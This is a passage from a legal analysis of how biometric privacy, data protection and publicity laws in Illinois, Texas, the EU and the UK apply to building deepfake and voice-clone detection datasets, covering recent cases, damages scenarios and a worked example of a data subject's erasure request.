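The retention rule is hard to apply to research. YouTube keeps face templates for up to three years after the last sign-in, which matches the law's outer limit. But a builder who scrapes videos has had no contact with the people in them, so it is unclear when the three years would start. The builder would also have to decide when a benchmark's purpose has been met, which is difficult if other teams still test detectors on it.

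The Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2019 that people can sue without showing that the measuring caused further harm. So the law comes fairly close to Kirkpatrick's view that using someone's face or voice can wrong them even if it does them no damage.

### What counts as a scan of a face

If software measures the face in a photograph, the measurements can be an identifier even though the photograph isn't. Courts have repeatedly rejected the view that the exclusion for photographs covers everything a builder does with one.

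The harder cases involve software that analyses a picture without measuring anyone's face. *Martell v. X Corp*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in June 2024, concerned a photograph of himself that Mark Martell had uploaded to X. The company checked it with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program that computes a hash of each image to recognise copies of known images, such as child abuse pictures. Martell argued that hashing a picture that contains a face must involve scanning the face.

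The judge dismissed the complaint because Martell gave no facts to support that step. A hash might represent the whole picture without recording anything specific to the face. The judge contrasted Martell's case with two others. In a case against Google, the plaintiff alleged that software found her face and mapped its contours. In one against McDonald's, the plaintiff alleged that a voice assistant measured customers' pitch and used the data to identify them.

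The judge also held that an identifier must be capable of identifying someone, reasoning that a business otherwise couldn't find the person to give them notice and get their consent.

This is a good but limited result for people who build abuse-image filters. The judge ruled on what Martell had alleged, made no finding about how PhotoDNA works, and allowed him to try again. He also rejected, at that stage, X's argument that a federal law blocked the suit because it protects websites that remove objectionable material in good faith. X's lawyers had cited no case in which that law defeated a BIPA claim, and the judge found none. Builders therefore can't assume that a protective purpose will be a defence.

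A federal appeals court in San Francisco took a similar view of identification the same month in *Zellmer v. Meta*. Facebook's photo-tagging feature had computed a "face signature" for everyone in a picture, including people without accounts, and compared it with users' stored templates. The judges held that the signatures of people without accounts weren't identifiers, because Facebook couldn't use them to work out who those people were. YouTube would have a similar argument about its likeness detection, which treats unenrolled people in much the same way.

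Applied to detection datasets, these rulings suggest that the risk depends on the kind of measurement:

- The box that a face detector draws around a face doesn't identify anyone, so it is very unlikely to count.
- A deepfake detector that looks for traces of faking software probably doesn't create an identifier either, since the traces say little about who the person is.
- Numbers from a face-recognition system are much riskier, even if the builder uses them only to pair lookalikes for face swaps. The system could use the same numbers to recognise those people elsewhere.
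- A detector tuned to one person's voice, as Subramani and colleagues proposed for the LibriVox reader, may need something very like a voiceprint of that person.

The builder may have to argue for years about whether a recording can identify the speaker. In June 2026, Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reported that a California federal judge had allowed an Illinois woman's case against Meta to continue. The two sides still disputed whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a form that could identify her.

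### Diversity in Faces and the question of place

In 2019, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million Flickr photographs with measurements of the faces in them. IBM meant it to help researchers make face recognition less biased, so it had a protective purpose, as a detection dataset does. Two Illinois men whose pictures were in it later sued Microsoft, Amazon and Google for obtaining the dataset without their consent.

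The men won an important point in 2021, when the judge in the Microsoft case accepted that face scans taken from photographs can be biometric identifiers. But in 2022 he gave both Microsoft and Amazon summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, because Illinois laws normally apply only within the state and the men couldn't show that the companies had acted mainly there. People working for the companies had downloaded the collection elsewhere and found it unsuitable. Google settled in 2025.

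Microsoft and Amazon won these cases because of where the downloading happened, so the courts never decided whether a company may use strangers' face measurements to make a system fairer. The result would have been much less certain for a company with its research lab in Chicago.

A recent case about voices also depended largely on location. Customers in Illinois phoned John Hancock, a financial services company, about their retirement accounts. Amazon's call-centre service handled the calls and sometimes used Pindrop, a security company, to check callers' identities by their voiceprints. Callers sued in 2019, saying that nobody had asked for their consent.

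The callers lost in May 2026, when the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services, Inc* (Porter, 2026). It held that Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) applies only if the relevant conduct "occurred primarily and substantially in Illinois". Amazon received the calls on servers in Virginia, Pindrop was in Georgia and John Hancock was in Massachusetts. The callers argued that the court should look at where they had been harmed, but the judges thought the location of the servers was the right focus.

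On this reasoning, the law would often not apply to a builder outside Illinois who downloads and measures an Illinois resident's videos. This is odd protection for the people measured, because they can't tell from a YouTube page where someone will process their voice. A company could also reduce its legal risk by putting its computers outside Illinois, without asking anyone for consent or changing how it measures them.

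A builder shouldn't rely on this too heavily, because the Third Circuit's decisions don't bind courts in Illinois, and a dataset project may have more links with the state than Amazon had in this case. For example, it might recruit speakers in Chicago or employ someone there to run the measuring software.

### A security company as a financial institution

Pindrop won for a different reason. BIPA doesn't apply to financial institutions covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, and the court decided that Pindrop was one, although it is a technology company.

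Porter reasoned that BIPA uses the federal law's definition of a financial institution, which includes businesses engaged in activities that the Federal Reserve considers closely related to banking. A Federal Reserve rule lists "authenticating the identity of persons conducting financial and nonfinancial transactions" as such an activity. The callers conceded that Pindrop did this for John Hancock's customers, so Porter concluded that Pindrop was exempt.

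The opinion is about authentication, meaning checking that callers are who they claim to be, rather than fraud detection in general. A tool that detects cloned voices checks whether the caller's voice came from a machine, which it could do without identifying the caller. A company that sells such a tool to banks can argue that spotting clones is part of authentication. The argument seems reasonable, but the court didn't have to consider it.

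The exemption would be harder to extend to a public dataset of fake phone calls, because the people who build one don't authenticate anybody. A detection laboratory at a private university may be exempt on other grounds. Federal judges in Illinois have dismissed BIPA suits against private universities as financial institutions because they lend money to students.

Shops are a useful test of how far the exemption goes. In August 2026, *Walmart sued over alleged voiceprint collection from customer calls* (Kimery, 2026) reported a proposed Illinois class action, a suit on behalf of a large group, that accuses Walmart of making voiceprints from customers' calls without the required consent. Walmart sells groceries, so the exemption seems unlikely to apply. But the Federal Reserve's rule includes "nonfinancial" transactions, and a company that authenticates callers for shops could try to claim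 the exemption by citing that word.

Dorsey & Whitney's *BIPA financial institution exemption* presents *McGoveran* as a sign of another shift towards defendants. If other courts follow the ruling, people would lose BIPA's protection against some of the companies that measure voices most often.

### Journalists and narrators against nine companies

A group of Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators has gone to court over whether training an AI system on recordings counts as collecting voiceprints. Over three days in May 2026, they filed nine class actions in Chicago's federal court against Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Samsung (Meisel, 2026, *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors*).

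These suits concern products that generate or process speech, not detection datasets, but builders of voice detectors often use the same kinds of recordings.

In Loevy & Loevy's complaint, *Rogers v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), the plaintiffs say that Amazon's speech models contain their voiceprints. According to the complaint, Amazon trained the models on a very large amount of recorded speech, including 100,000 hours of "public domain" speech for one model. The plaintiffs' theory is that, during training, a model learns the features that make each voice distinctive and stores them in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. They say Amazon can't simply delete the voiceprints as it could delete entries in a database, and they ask the court to make Amazon destroy or retrain the models. They also make publicity claims, which concern the commercial use of a person's identity.

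BIPA contains no exception for recordings in the public domain. If the theory is right, LibriVox readers in Illinois could have claims against companies that train on their audiobooks, because putting a recording in the public domain doesn't amount to signing a release for a voiceprint.

The plaintiffs will probably have the most difficulty with identification, and experts Meisel mentions also think it could decide the cases. A model trained on one woman's voice, like the LJSpeech systems, reproduces that voice on request, so it is fairly natural to say that the model contains a description of it. It is much less clear that anyone could recover one journalist's voice from a model trained on hundreds of thousands of speakers. The claim is weaker still against a deepfake detector, since it can't generate anyone's voice.

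The plaintiffs also have to show that the companies used their recordings. According to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, upheld the dismissal of a case brought by Samsung phone and tablet users in August 2026 because they hadn't plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data. Speech companies often describe their training data only in general terms, which makes it hard for plaintiffs to show that their recordings were included.

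Builders of public detection datasets are more exposed to lawsuits if they name their sources, because this gives speakers evidence that their recordings were used. For example, anyone can look up whether a particular reader is in LJSpeech. The legal risk gives builders a reason to document their speakers less thoroughly. Those whom Staněk and colleagues criticised for disclosing too little may be in a safer legal position.

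Location is also in dispute. Lindsey Dorcus, one of the plaintiffs, recorded more than 200 audiobooks in a home studio in Chicago, and the complaint cites Amazon's offices in the city. After *McGoveran*, Amazon will probably reply that the relevant location is where it trained the models.

Google and Meta asked judges in late July to dismiss the cases against them, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). The plaintiffs' allegations were still unproven on 20 October, when Yelovets listed the open questions in *When a voice becomes data*. These include whether the data could identify a speaker, whether the defendant collected or controlled it, and where this happened.

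### What 80 speakers could cost

Until recently, damages under Illinois law could depend more on the number of scans than on the number of people scanned. In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a new claim arises every time someone scans a person without consent. If the LJSpeech reader had lived in Illinois and a company there had computed a voiceprint from each of her 13,100 clips without consent, she could have sought $13.1 million, at $1,000 per claim.

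The Illinois legislature amended the state's biometric privacy law in August 2024. If a company repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method, that now counts as one violation with "at most, one recovery". The LJSpeech reader's claim for collection would fall to $1,000, or $5,000 if the company acted intentionally or recklessly.

Lower courts then disagreed about whether the new limit applied to cases filed before the change. On 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit decided in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that it does. Canter explains in *Seventh Circuit holds that BIPA amendment applies retroactively* that Illinois courts generally apply changes in remedies to pending cases, and that the judges saw the amendment as a change of that kind. The judges were predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would read an Illinois law, and that court could still disagree.

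Plaintiffs could also receive less than the standard sums. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* quotes the judges as saying that the words "at most" mean plaintiffs "might not even be entitled to the full award".

After *Clay*, parties can still argue about how many awards one person can get. Reed Smith's *The Clay decision* describes the limit as one recovery per person, while Benesch's *BIPA Game Changer* (2026) describes it as one per person "per violation type". The plaintiffs in the Amazon case ask for a separate award under each of five subsections, which cover retention, collection, profit, disclosure and security.

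The law's wording gives the plaintiffs some support. Its limit on repeated violations has one rule for collection and another for disclosure, and neither mentions the other three subsections. But a separate award for each subsection violated would partly undo the legislature's effort to limit damages, and judges may not want to allow that.

The difference is large even for a modest dataset. Suppose a company computes voiceprints for 2,000 speakers without asking them, 80 of whom live in Illinois, roughly the state's share of the American population. Suppose also that the court accepts that the conduct happened in Illinois and that no exemption applies.

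| Reading of the law | All violations negligent | All intentional or reckless |
|---|---|---|
| One award per person | $80,000 | $400,000 |
| One award per person under each of five subsections | $400,000 | $2,000,000 |

Legal fees would be added to these amounts. The speakers would have to prove a violation of every subsection to recover the amount in the second row, so a builder who kept the voiceprints secure and never shared them should owe less.

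Sharing voiceprints could increase the amount speakers can claim. The limit on awards for disclosure covers repeated disclosures "to the same recipient", which suggests that each new recipient may count separately. If the company sent the 80 voiceprints to ten laboratories, the speakers could ask for $800,000 for disclosure alone at the lower rate. On Reed Smith's reading, each speaker would still get only one award. A builder can avoid the question by sharing recordings without voiceprints, but the laboratories would then need releases for anything they measured themselves.

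Asking all 2,000 speakers for consent and paying each the $7 that Barrington and colleagues paid DeepSpeak participants would cost $14,000 before fees and staff time, less than a fifth of the smallest figure in the table.

Actual payments depend on settlements. Meisel reports that Whole Foods paid $300,000 in 2023 to settle a case brought by 330 warehouse workers over voiceprints, the first BIPA settlement of its kind. That is about $900 per worker before any legal fees.

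### The Texas exemption for safety tools

The Texas Legislature's *Biometric Identifiers*, amended from January 2026, covers nearly the same measurements as BIPA. Anyone who captures one for a commercial purpose must first inform the person and get their consent, though not necessarily in writing. The penalty can reach $25,000 for each violation, but only the state's attorney general can collect it, so people in a dataset can't claim it for themselves.

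One of the new provisions, subsection (b-1), covers scraping. A picture or recording on the internet doesn't by itself show that the person in it was informed and consented, unless that person made it public. For example, a wedding guest doesn't consent to a face scan by appearing in a photographer's Flickr album. The rule doesn't protect someone who posts their own video blog. The subsection doesn't define posting a video as consent, but a company would certainly argue that it is.

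This treats two people with similar expectations differently, since the video blogger probably thought no more about face geometry than the wedding guest did.

The exemptions in subsection (e) remove most of this protection where AI is involved. Under (e)(2), the law doesn't apply to biometric identifiers used in developing, training or evaluating AI systems, unless someone uses or deploys the system to identify a specific individual. An ordinary deepfake detector checks whether a clip is fake without identifying the person in it, so its builder should be exempt.

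Subsection (e)(3) exempts AI developed or deployed to prevent or detect fraud, identity theft, harassment, "malicious or deceptive activities" or any other illegal activity. It has no exception for systems that identify people, so it exempts tools that (e)(2) may not, such as one that searches videos for a particular politician's face to find fakes of her, or one that recognises a known fraudster's voice.

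These exemptions apply to the whole section, including the rule about public pictures, so a company could scrape the wedding album, measure the guests' faces and train a deepfake detector on them without asking anyone. In Illinois, the same company would need a written release from every guest whose face it measured, unless one of the defences described above applied. Whether a protective purpose justifies such a broad exemption is a separate moral question.

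The exemption also depends on how the identifiers are used later. Under subsection (f), if a company captures identifiers to train an AI system and later uses them for a commercial purpose outside the exemptions, it must follow the rules on possession and destruction and can face the penalties. For example, if a company trained a fraud detector on customers' voiceprints and later used them to recognise shoppers for advertising, it would then have to protect the voiceprints and destroy them within a year after their purpose ended. It could sell or disclose them only in a few listed situations.

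Subsection (f) mentions possession and destruction but doesn't clearly require the company to later get the consent it skipped. It also applies only to purposes outside the exemptions, and (e)(2) exempts most AI development, whether or not the product relates to safety. A company could collect voiceprints for a clone detector and later use them to train a commercial voice generator. The wording suggests that the second use would be exempt too, as long as nobody used the generator to identify a specific person.

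## Checking data protection law in the EU and the UK

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable living person, whereas Illinois and Texas regulate the measuring of faces and voices. The GDPR covers copying a stranger's video, measuring the face in it and making a fake from it. It also covers collecting posts or emails if someone could reasonably work out who wrote them.

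Suppose a university or company in the EU wants to train a deepfake detector on 1,000 videos scraped from YouTube. The GDPR doesn't forbid this outright, but the developer has to justify it in advance and is accountable to the people in the videos afterwards.

### When a face becomes biometric data

The strictest rules, in Article 9, cover "special categories" of data, such as health, ethnic origin, political opinions and biometric data used to identify someone. A builder may use such data only if one of a short list of exceptions applies.

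An ordinary photo or video isn't biometric data. Under Article 4(14) of the GDPR, biometric data must result from "specific technical processing" that allows or confirms a person's unique identification. Recital 51, part of the law's explanatory preamble, applies this to photographs, which count only when they are processed by technical means that allow such identification. Article 9 covers biometric data only when the builder's purpose is to identify a person uniquely.

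The box that a face detector draws isn't biometric data, but the numbers from a face-recognition system probably are. A builder who uses those numbers only to pair lookalikes for face swaps can argue that Article 9 doesn't apply, because they aren't identifying anyone. That argument fails if the builder uses the same numbers to find every clip of one woman and keep her out of both the training and test sets. In Illinois, the test is mostly whether the numbers could identify her, regardless of why the builder uses them.

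A video can contain other sensitive information, as when a blogger talks about an illness. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection regulators. Under its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), special categories include information that someone could deduce from the data. A strict reading might cover almost any face, since faces suggest ethnicity, though recital 51 weighs against that reading for photographs. A builder who labels people's ethnicity to test a detector for fairness, as Chandra and colleagues did for part of their material, is much more clearly using special-category data.

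Three of the exceptions could help a detector builder:

- **Explicit consent.** This works for recruits but not for strangers.
- **Data the person has "manifestly made public".** According to the EDPB, a video blogger's own posts can meet this test, but a photo posted by a friend doesn't. Publishing one piece of sensitive data also doesn't make other data of the same kind public, so a blogger who shows her face arguably hasn't published a face template that someone computes later.
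- **A national or EU law that permits the research, under Article 9(2)(j).** Germany, Denmark and Finland have such laws, each with its own conditions. The same project can therefore be lawful in one member state and need consent in another.

### Consent, public task or legitimate interests

Even a video with nothing sensitive in it needs a legal basis under Article 6. For recruited participants, the obvious basis is consent. The EDPB accepts "broad consent" to a field of research when later projects aren't yet known, but a form that mentions only "scientific research" is too vague. The EDPB also warns that payment can undermine consent if it makes up a significant part of someone's regular income. The £6 that BabelFake's participants received is probably too small for that.

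To use strangers' data, a public university will usually rely on public task as its legal basis. The task must be set out in EU or national law, such as Sweden's law on higher education. A private body can also use this basis if the law covers its activities. Otherwise it will probably need to use legitimate interests, which public authorities can't use for their official tasks.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how legitimate interests apply to AI models. The builder must show all of the following:

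1. It is pursuing a legitimate interest, which has to be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative.
2. It needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and no less intrusive way is available.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data don't override its own.

### The test applied to a deepfake detector

A detector easily meets the condition that its purpose be legitimate. The EDPB gives "developing an AI system to detect fraudulent content or behaviour" as an example of a possible legitimate interest.

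Necessity is harder to show. Builders have made large datasets with paid volunteers, and nobody appears to have measured how much adding scraped recordings improves a detector when the fakes are equally recent. Saying that detectors "need realistic data" therefore doesn't show that a builder needs data from the people whose recordings were scraped.

The EDPB's opinion leaves room for argument about how much better the scraped data has to be. The EDPB compares the builder's plan with alternatives that would work "just as effectively". But it also cites Advocate General Poiares Maduro, an adviser to the EU's top court, who wrote in a 2008 case about Germany's central register of foreign nationals that an alternative need only "perform adequately". Suppose again that adding scraped videos raises detection from 80% to 84%. The extra four points could justify scraping under the EDPB's wording,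 but might not under the Advocate General's if 80% is good enough for the tool's job.

Balancing depends on details the builder controls. The EDPB considers how sensitive the data is, how much of it there is, whether the people include children, and what might happen to them later. It treats scraping as a particular risk because scraping is indiscriminate and can happen without people's knowledge. It also considers whether people could reasonably have expected the use, which depends partly on who posted the material and whether they know it is online. A sentence in a privacy policy isn't enough to create that expectation.

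The EDPB accepts two considerations in the builder's favour. Identifying harmful content can protect people's mental integrity, and the people in the data may themselves benefit. That benefit varies from person to person. A celebrity whom scammers keep imitating has more to gain from a detector than a guitar teacher with 300 subscribers does.

The builder can also improve its case with safeguards beyond what the law requires. The EDPB suggests leaving out sensitive sources, waiting between collection and training so that people have time to object, offering an opt-out that needs no reason, and avoiding websites that clearly object to scraping for AI training. YouTube's terms forbid automated scraping without permission, so a builder who takes videos from there will find it hard to claim that last safeguard.

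A project would have a fair chance of passing if it used only videos that adults had posted on their own channels, wrote to each channel, waited two months, made bland fakes and kept everything on a secure server. However good its purpose, a project would probably fail if it took any face it found, published the clips with names and trained face-swapping models.

### What counts as research

The GDPR relaxes several duties for scientific research. The EDPB's guidelines on this are a draft that was open for comment until 25 June 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026). A project that meets all six factors in the draft is presumed to be research. If it doesn't meet them all, the people running it have to explain why it should still count.

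| Factor | University dataset with a published paper | Company's private detector |
|---|---|---|
| Methodical approach | Usually met | Usually met |
| Ethical standards | Doubtful if no board considered the people in the clips | Often no outside review |
| Verifiable, shared results | Met | Not met if the company keeps everything secret |
| Independent, qualified researchers | Usually met | Depends on who controls the questions and publication |
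| Aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing | Met | Possible, since commercial aims are allowed too |
| Potential to add knowledge or apply it in a new way | Usually met | Depends on the work |

A company can qualify. One of the EDPB's examples is a start-up that studies bias in generative AI with a university, goes through ethical review and publishes the results. But the company couldn't assume that this status also covers a product it later trains privately on the data.

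Research status helps most with reuse. The law presumes that research is compatible with the original purpose of collection, although the new user still needs a legal basis. A researcher may also store data for longer, and research often carries significant weight in the balancing part of the legitimate-interests test.

In return, Article 89 requires safeguards. Researchers must use anonymous data if it serves their purpose. Otherwise, they must use pseudonymous data, with names and other identifiers kept separately. They may use directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. Developers can't train a face-swap detector well on blurred faces, but they rarely need names. The EDPB also suggests secure systems that let approved researchers work on data remotely without downloading it. This would be a considerable change, because most detection datasets are designed to be downloaded.

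### Telling the people in the videos

Under Article 14, a builder who gets personal data from somewhere other than the person must normally tell them within a month. Article 14(5)(b) makes an exception where this is impossible, would take disproportionate effort, or would seriously impair the research.

The EDPB reads the exception narrowly. Large numbers of people, missing contact details and data more than ten years old can all make the effort of notifying people disproportionate, but the builder has to weigh that effort against how not knowing would affect them. In one EDPB example, psychologists who collect public social media profiles notify the users through the platform.

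A builder using 1,000 YouTube videos could probably message most of the channel owners, but it would have more trouble finding someone whom a broadcaster interviewed in the street. It should still publish a notice for people it can't reach, for instance on a website. A list of the source videos would let people check whether they are included, though it would also help anyone who wanted to find those people or sue the builder.

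### Objecting and demanding erasure

People can object under Article 21 when the builder relies on a public task or legitimate interests. They must give reasons relating to their own situation. The builder must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. A builder doing research can also refuse if the work is necessary for a task in the public interest. The EDPB thinks a private builder can refuse on this ground too, if its legitimate interest coincides with a public one.

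A successful objection normally leads to erasure. Under Article 17(3)(d), a researcher can refuse to erase data only if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB treats this condition as difficult to meet and considers how many people are in the dataset. Erasing one person's data may do little damage to a large study but a great deal to a small one.

For detection datasets, this has the awkward result that people can have a weaker claim to removal when a dataset depends more on them. Someone who appears in one of 1,000 clips has a strong claim. The woman behind LJSpeech is the only speaker in her dataset, and LJ-Spoof alone contains about 2.8 million fakes of her voice. Yet a European laboratory would have a better argument for refusing her request, because removing her voice would leave nothing in the dataset.

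Builders may also argue that deleting clips from a benchmark makes old results impossible to repeat. The European Data Protection Board accepts reproducibility as a possible reason to keep data after a project ends. But a builder would have to show that losing those particular clips would seriously impair the research, and removing one clip in 1,000 barely changes a detector's average score.

Data protection law may still apply to a model after a clip it was trained on is erased. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of getting personal data out of it is insignificant. A detector that returns a single score may meet that test, but a face-swapping model with a decoder that draws one particular person plainly doesn't. If a company trains a model unlawfully but the finished model is anonymous, the EDPB says the original breach shouldn't affect the model's later use. That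 gives companies some incentive to break the rules first and anonymise afterwards, although regulators can still punish the breach.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping of facial images" from the internet or CCTV. The ban, which has applied since February 2025, was a response to companies that gather billions of photographs so customers can look up a stranger's face.

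An ordinary detection dataset seems to fall outside the EU AI Act's ban on building facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping, because researchers use the faces to learn what fakes look like, not to identify people. Scraping is also targeted if a project searches for named people, as Celeb-DF did with 59 celebrities. The risk is greater if a builder scrapes faces indiscriminately, computes a template for each and stores the templates so that anyone can search them. The European Commission took the view in its 2025 guidelines on the ban that a database can be covered even if recognition isn't its only purpose.

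The Act also excludes AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a product goes on the market. A university that only studies detectors may therefore never be covered by it, but a company that sells one will be. Neither exclusion affects the GDPR.

As first passed, Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act let providers of "high-risk" systems use special-category data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data wouldn't work and they applied strict safeguards. Most deepfake detectors aren't high-risk, but one that police use to judge whether evidence is reliable can be. The Commission proposed widening this allowance in its Digital Omnibus package of amendments. The AI part of that package has been in force since July 2026, so a builder should check the amended text before collecting ethnicity labels.

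### The Digital Omnibus in late 2026

The part of the Omnibus that would change the GDPR isn't law yet. Member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and must then negotiate a final text with the governments and the Commission (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

EU governments now want the GDPR to state that legitimate interests can justify developing and running AI. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they explicitly opposed such an article.

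The change would probably matter less to detector builders than to their critics. Builders can already rely on legitimate interests, and they would still have to balance those interests against people's rights. The EU's data protection authorities saw no need for the new article, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. In *AI*, the privacy group noyb is much harsher, describing the governments' text as "creating massive loopholes".

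KIberblick reports two other provisions that could affect a detection dataset:

- The right to object would apply to AI processing whatever its legal basis.
- Sensitive data could remain in training data only incidentally. A builder would have to delete it on finding it or, if that wasn't technically possible, keep it out of the system's output. This wouldn't help anyone who deliberately adds ethnicity labels or computes templates to identify people.

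The definition of scientific research could matter more. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) describes rival amendments in Parliament. Some would confirm that developing and testing AI can be research, while others would exclude developing, training or optimising it. If the exclusion passed, a university training a deepfake detector could no longer rely on the research provisions at all. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, worries instead that a broad definition would let companies use research exemptions for large-scale commercial AI. The presidency of the Council of the EU suggested a definition close to the EDPB's six factors. That definition would let a careful university project qualify without covering every product team.

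### The UK's wider definition

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines scientific research as "any research that can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded and whether commercial or not. The definition includes technological development that can reasonably be described as scientific.

The UK test for research is easier to meet than the EDPB's six factors. A London company that runs careful experiments on a voice detector but never publishes them can reasonably claim to be doing research. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, it would normally also have to show that the research is in the public interest to use sensitive data without consent.

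The 2025 Act also created "recognised" legitimate interests, which organisations don't have to balance against the interests of the people whose data they use. One is detecting, investigating or preventing crime, which a bank that checks calls for cloned voices could rely on. A company that scrapes voices to build a dataset could try to rely on it too, but it would have to show that those voices were necessary for preventing crime. That would be hard to show if the dataset only might improve a detector in the future.

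### A letter to the university

Suppose Elena, a guitar teacher in Spain, learns from a pupil that she appears in a deepfake dataset. A public university in another EU country scraped a video of one of her lessons, along with 999 other people's videos. It swapped faces between her video and a stranger's, then shared the files with 60 laboratories. The university relies on its public task as the legal basis for this and never told her.

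On 1 March, she emails the university to ask what it has and to demand that it stop using the material and delete it. She doesn't need a lawyer or a special form, and she doesn't have to cite any articles of the law.

The university must answer by 1 April, free of charge. It can take until 1 June if the request is complex, but only if it explains the delay by 1 April. If it has real doubts about who she is, it can ask for more information. A link to her video and a message from her channel should usually be enough, and the university then wouldn't have to run face recognition on everyone else in the dataset.

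Its answer should cover:

- **What it holds.** Elena can have a copy of her video and the fakes that show her. The university may need to obscure the other person in the swaps, who has rights as well.
- **Why and for how long.** It has to explain its purposes and how long it will keep the files.
- **Where they came from and who has them.** The EU's top court held in 2023 that people who ask are normally entitled to the names of the recipients, so "research partners" won't do if the university has a list of the 60 laboratories.
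- **Why nobody told her.** She posted the video on her own channel, where the university could have sent her a message. "Disproportionate effort" is a weak excuse here.
- **Whether it accepts her objection.** She can explain that her pupils are children and that their parents might see the fakes. The university would have to show that it still needs her in particular.

National law can limit some of these rights for research, and the EDPB lists provisions in Denmark, Finland and Italy as examples. Suppose this country has no such limit. The dataset includes 999 other people, so the university would struggle to show that deleting Elena's data seriously harms its research. It should therefore delete her video and the fakes made from it. It must also tell the 60 laboratories about the deletion, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Each laboratory that uses the files for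 its own research is responsible for its own copy, so Elena may have to write to some of them herself.

If the university refuses, it must give its reasons within the same time limit and tell her how to challenge the refusal. She can complain free of charge to the Spanish data protection authority, because she lives in Spain, or to the authority in the university's country. She can also ask a court for compensation, including for distress. She would have to show that she suffered some harm, since the EU's top court has held that a breach of the law alone isn't enough.

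If Elena lived in Leeds and the university were British, the time limits would be much the same. She would normally complain to the university first. Since June 2026, UK organisations have had to provide a way to complain about data protection and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. If the complaint didn't resolve the problem, she could go to court or to the Information Commissioner's Office, which the 2025 Act replaces with a new Information Commission.

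## Checking rights over likeness and voice

Elena's letter relied on data protection law. In the United States, people may instead have a right of publicity, which lets them control how others profit from their name, face or voice. The right typically applies when a company puts an actor's photograph in an advertisement without asking her. States have their own versions of this right, and some have added rules on digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of real people.

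### The elements of a publicity claim

People who sue usually have to show that someone used their identity, gained a commercial advantage from it and didn't have their consent.

A person is identifiable if other people could recognise them, as they usually can in a genuine sample. A face swap may identify two people, since friends could recognise the donor's face and the target's voice or living room. An ordinary viewer can't recognise anyone from a list of numbers computed from a face, so measuring faces matters much less for likeness rights than under biometric privacy laws.

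A company that sells a detector has an obvious commercial purpose, but a university that gives its dataset away usually doesn't. This matters because New York's law covers use for advertising or trade, and the Illinois law covers sales, advertising and fundraising. California courts also recognise an older form of the claim, in which the defendant's advantage can be commercial "or otherwise".

Scraped data comes without consent from the people in it, and New York and Illinois require written consent. Recruited participants have given some consent, but it may not cover voice cloning.

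That leaves the question of use, which is the hardest to answer for a dataset.

### Whether training uses someone's likeness

When a company trains a detector on an actor's interviews, nobody outside the company sees or hears her as a result. The company can argue that it used recordings of her but not her identity. The Illinois Right of Publicity Act gives this argument some support, because it defines a commercial purpose as the "public use or holding out" of someone's identity, and training on a private server is hard to describe as either.

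The opposing argument is that a company can profit from a voice without playing the original recording to anyone. On this basis, the journalists and narrators suing Amazon claim, through their lawyers Loevy & Loevy, that it broke the Illinois publicity law by using their voices to build and sell products that mimic them. They also make biometric claims. Two of the plaintiffs narrate audiobooks sold through Audible, which Amazon owns. According to the complaint, Amazon also sells AI narration through Audible, so the narrators have to compete with a product built from their own recordings.

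Even if the plaintiffs win, their argument may not extend to detectors. A voice generator can take work from the people whose voices it was trained on, but a detector only produces a score, so it doesn't compete with narrators. It also usually doesn't matter whose voices a detector is trained on, since other speakers of the same language would do as well. Identity does matter for a detector tuned to one politician, because the company needs recordings of that person. It also matters for Celeb-DF, which uses celebrities partly because viewers know their faces.

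A company can also turn training data into advertising by showing it to customers. Suppose a vendor plays a real clip of an actor next to a fake to show that its detector can tell them apart. The actor would have a much stronger claim, even if training the detector didn't count as using her identity.

### Two voice actors and a promise of research

In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (Oetken, 2025), two New York voice actors sued a company that sells text-to-speech software. The judge was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so he assumed the facts in their complaint were true.

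In 2020, an anonymous customer on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, paid the actor Paul Lehrman $1,200 for voice recordings. Lehrman asked for a guarantee about their use, and the customer told him they were for "research purposes only". Another customer had paid the actor Linnea Sage $400 to record what he called test scripts for radio advertisements, which he promised to keep internal. Both customers worked for Lovo. The actors later heard a podcast narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice, and discovered that Lovo was selling clones of their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

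Judge Paul Oetken allowed their claims under New York's publicity law to continue. Lovo had argued that the law didn't protect living people from digital replicas because New York has a separate rule on replicas of dead people. Oetken disagreed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025).

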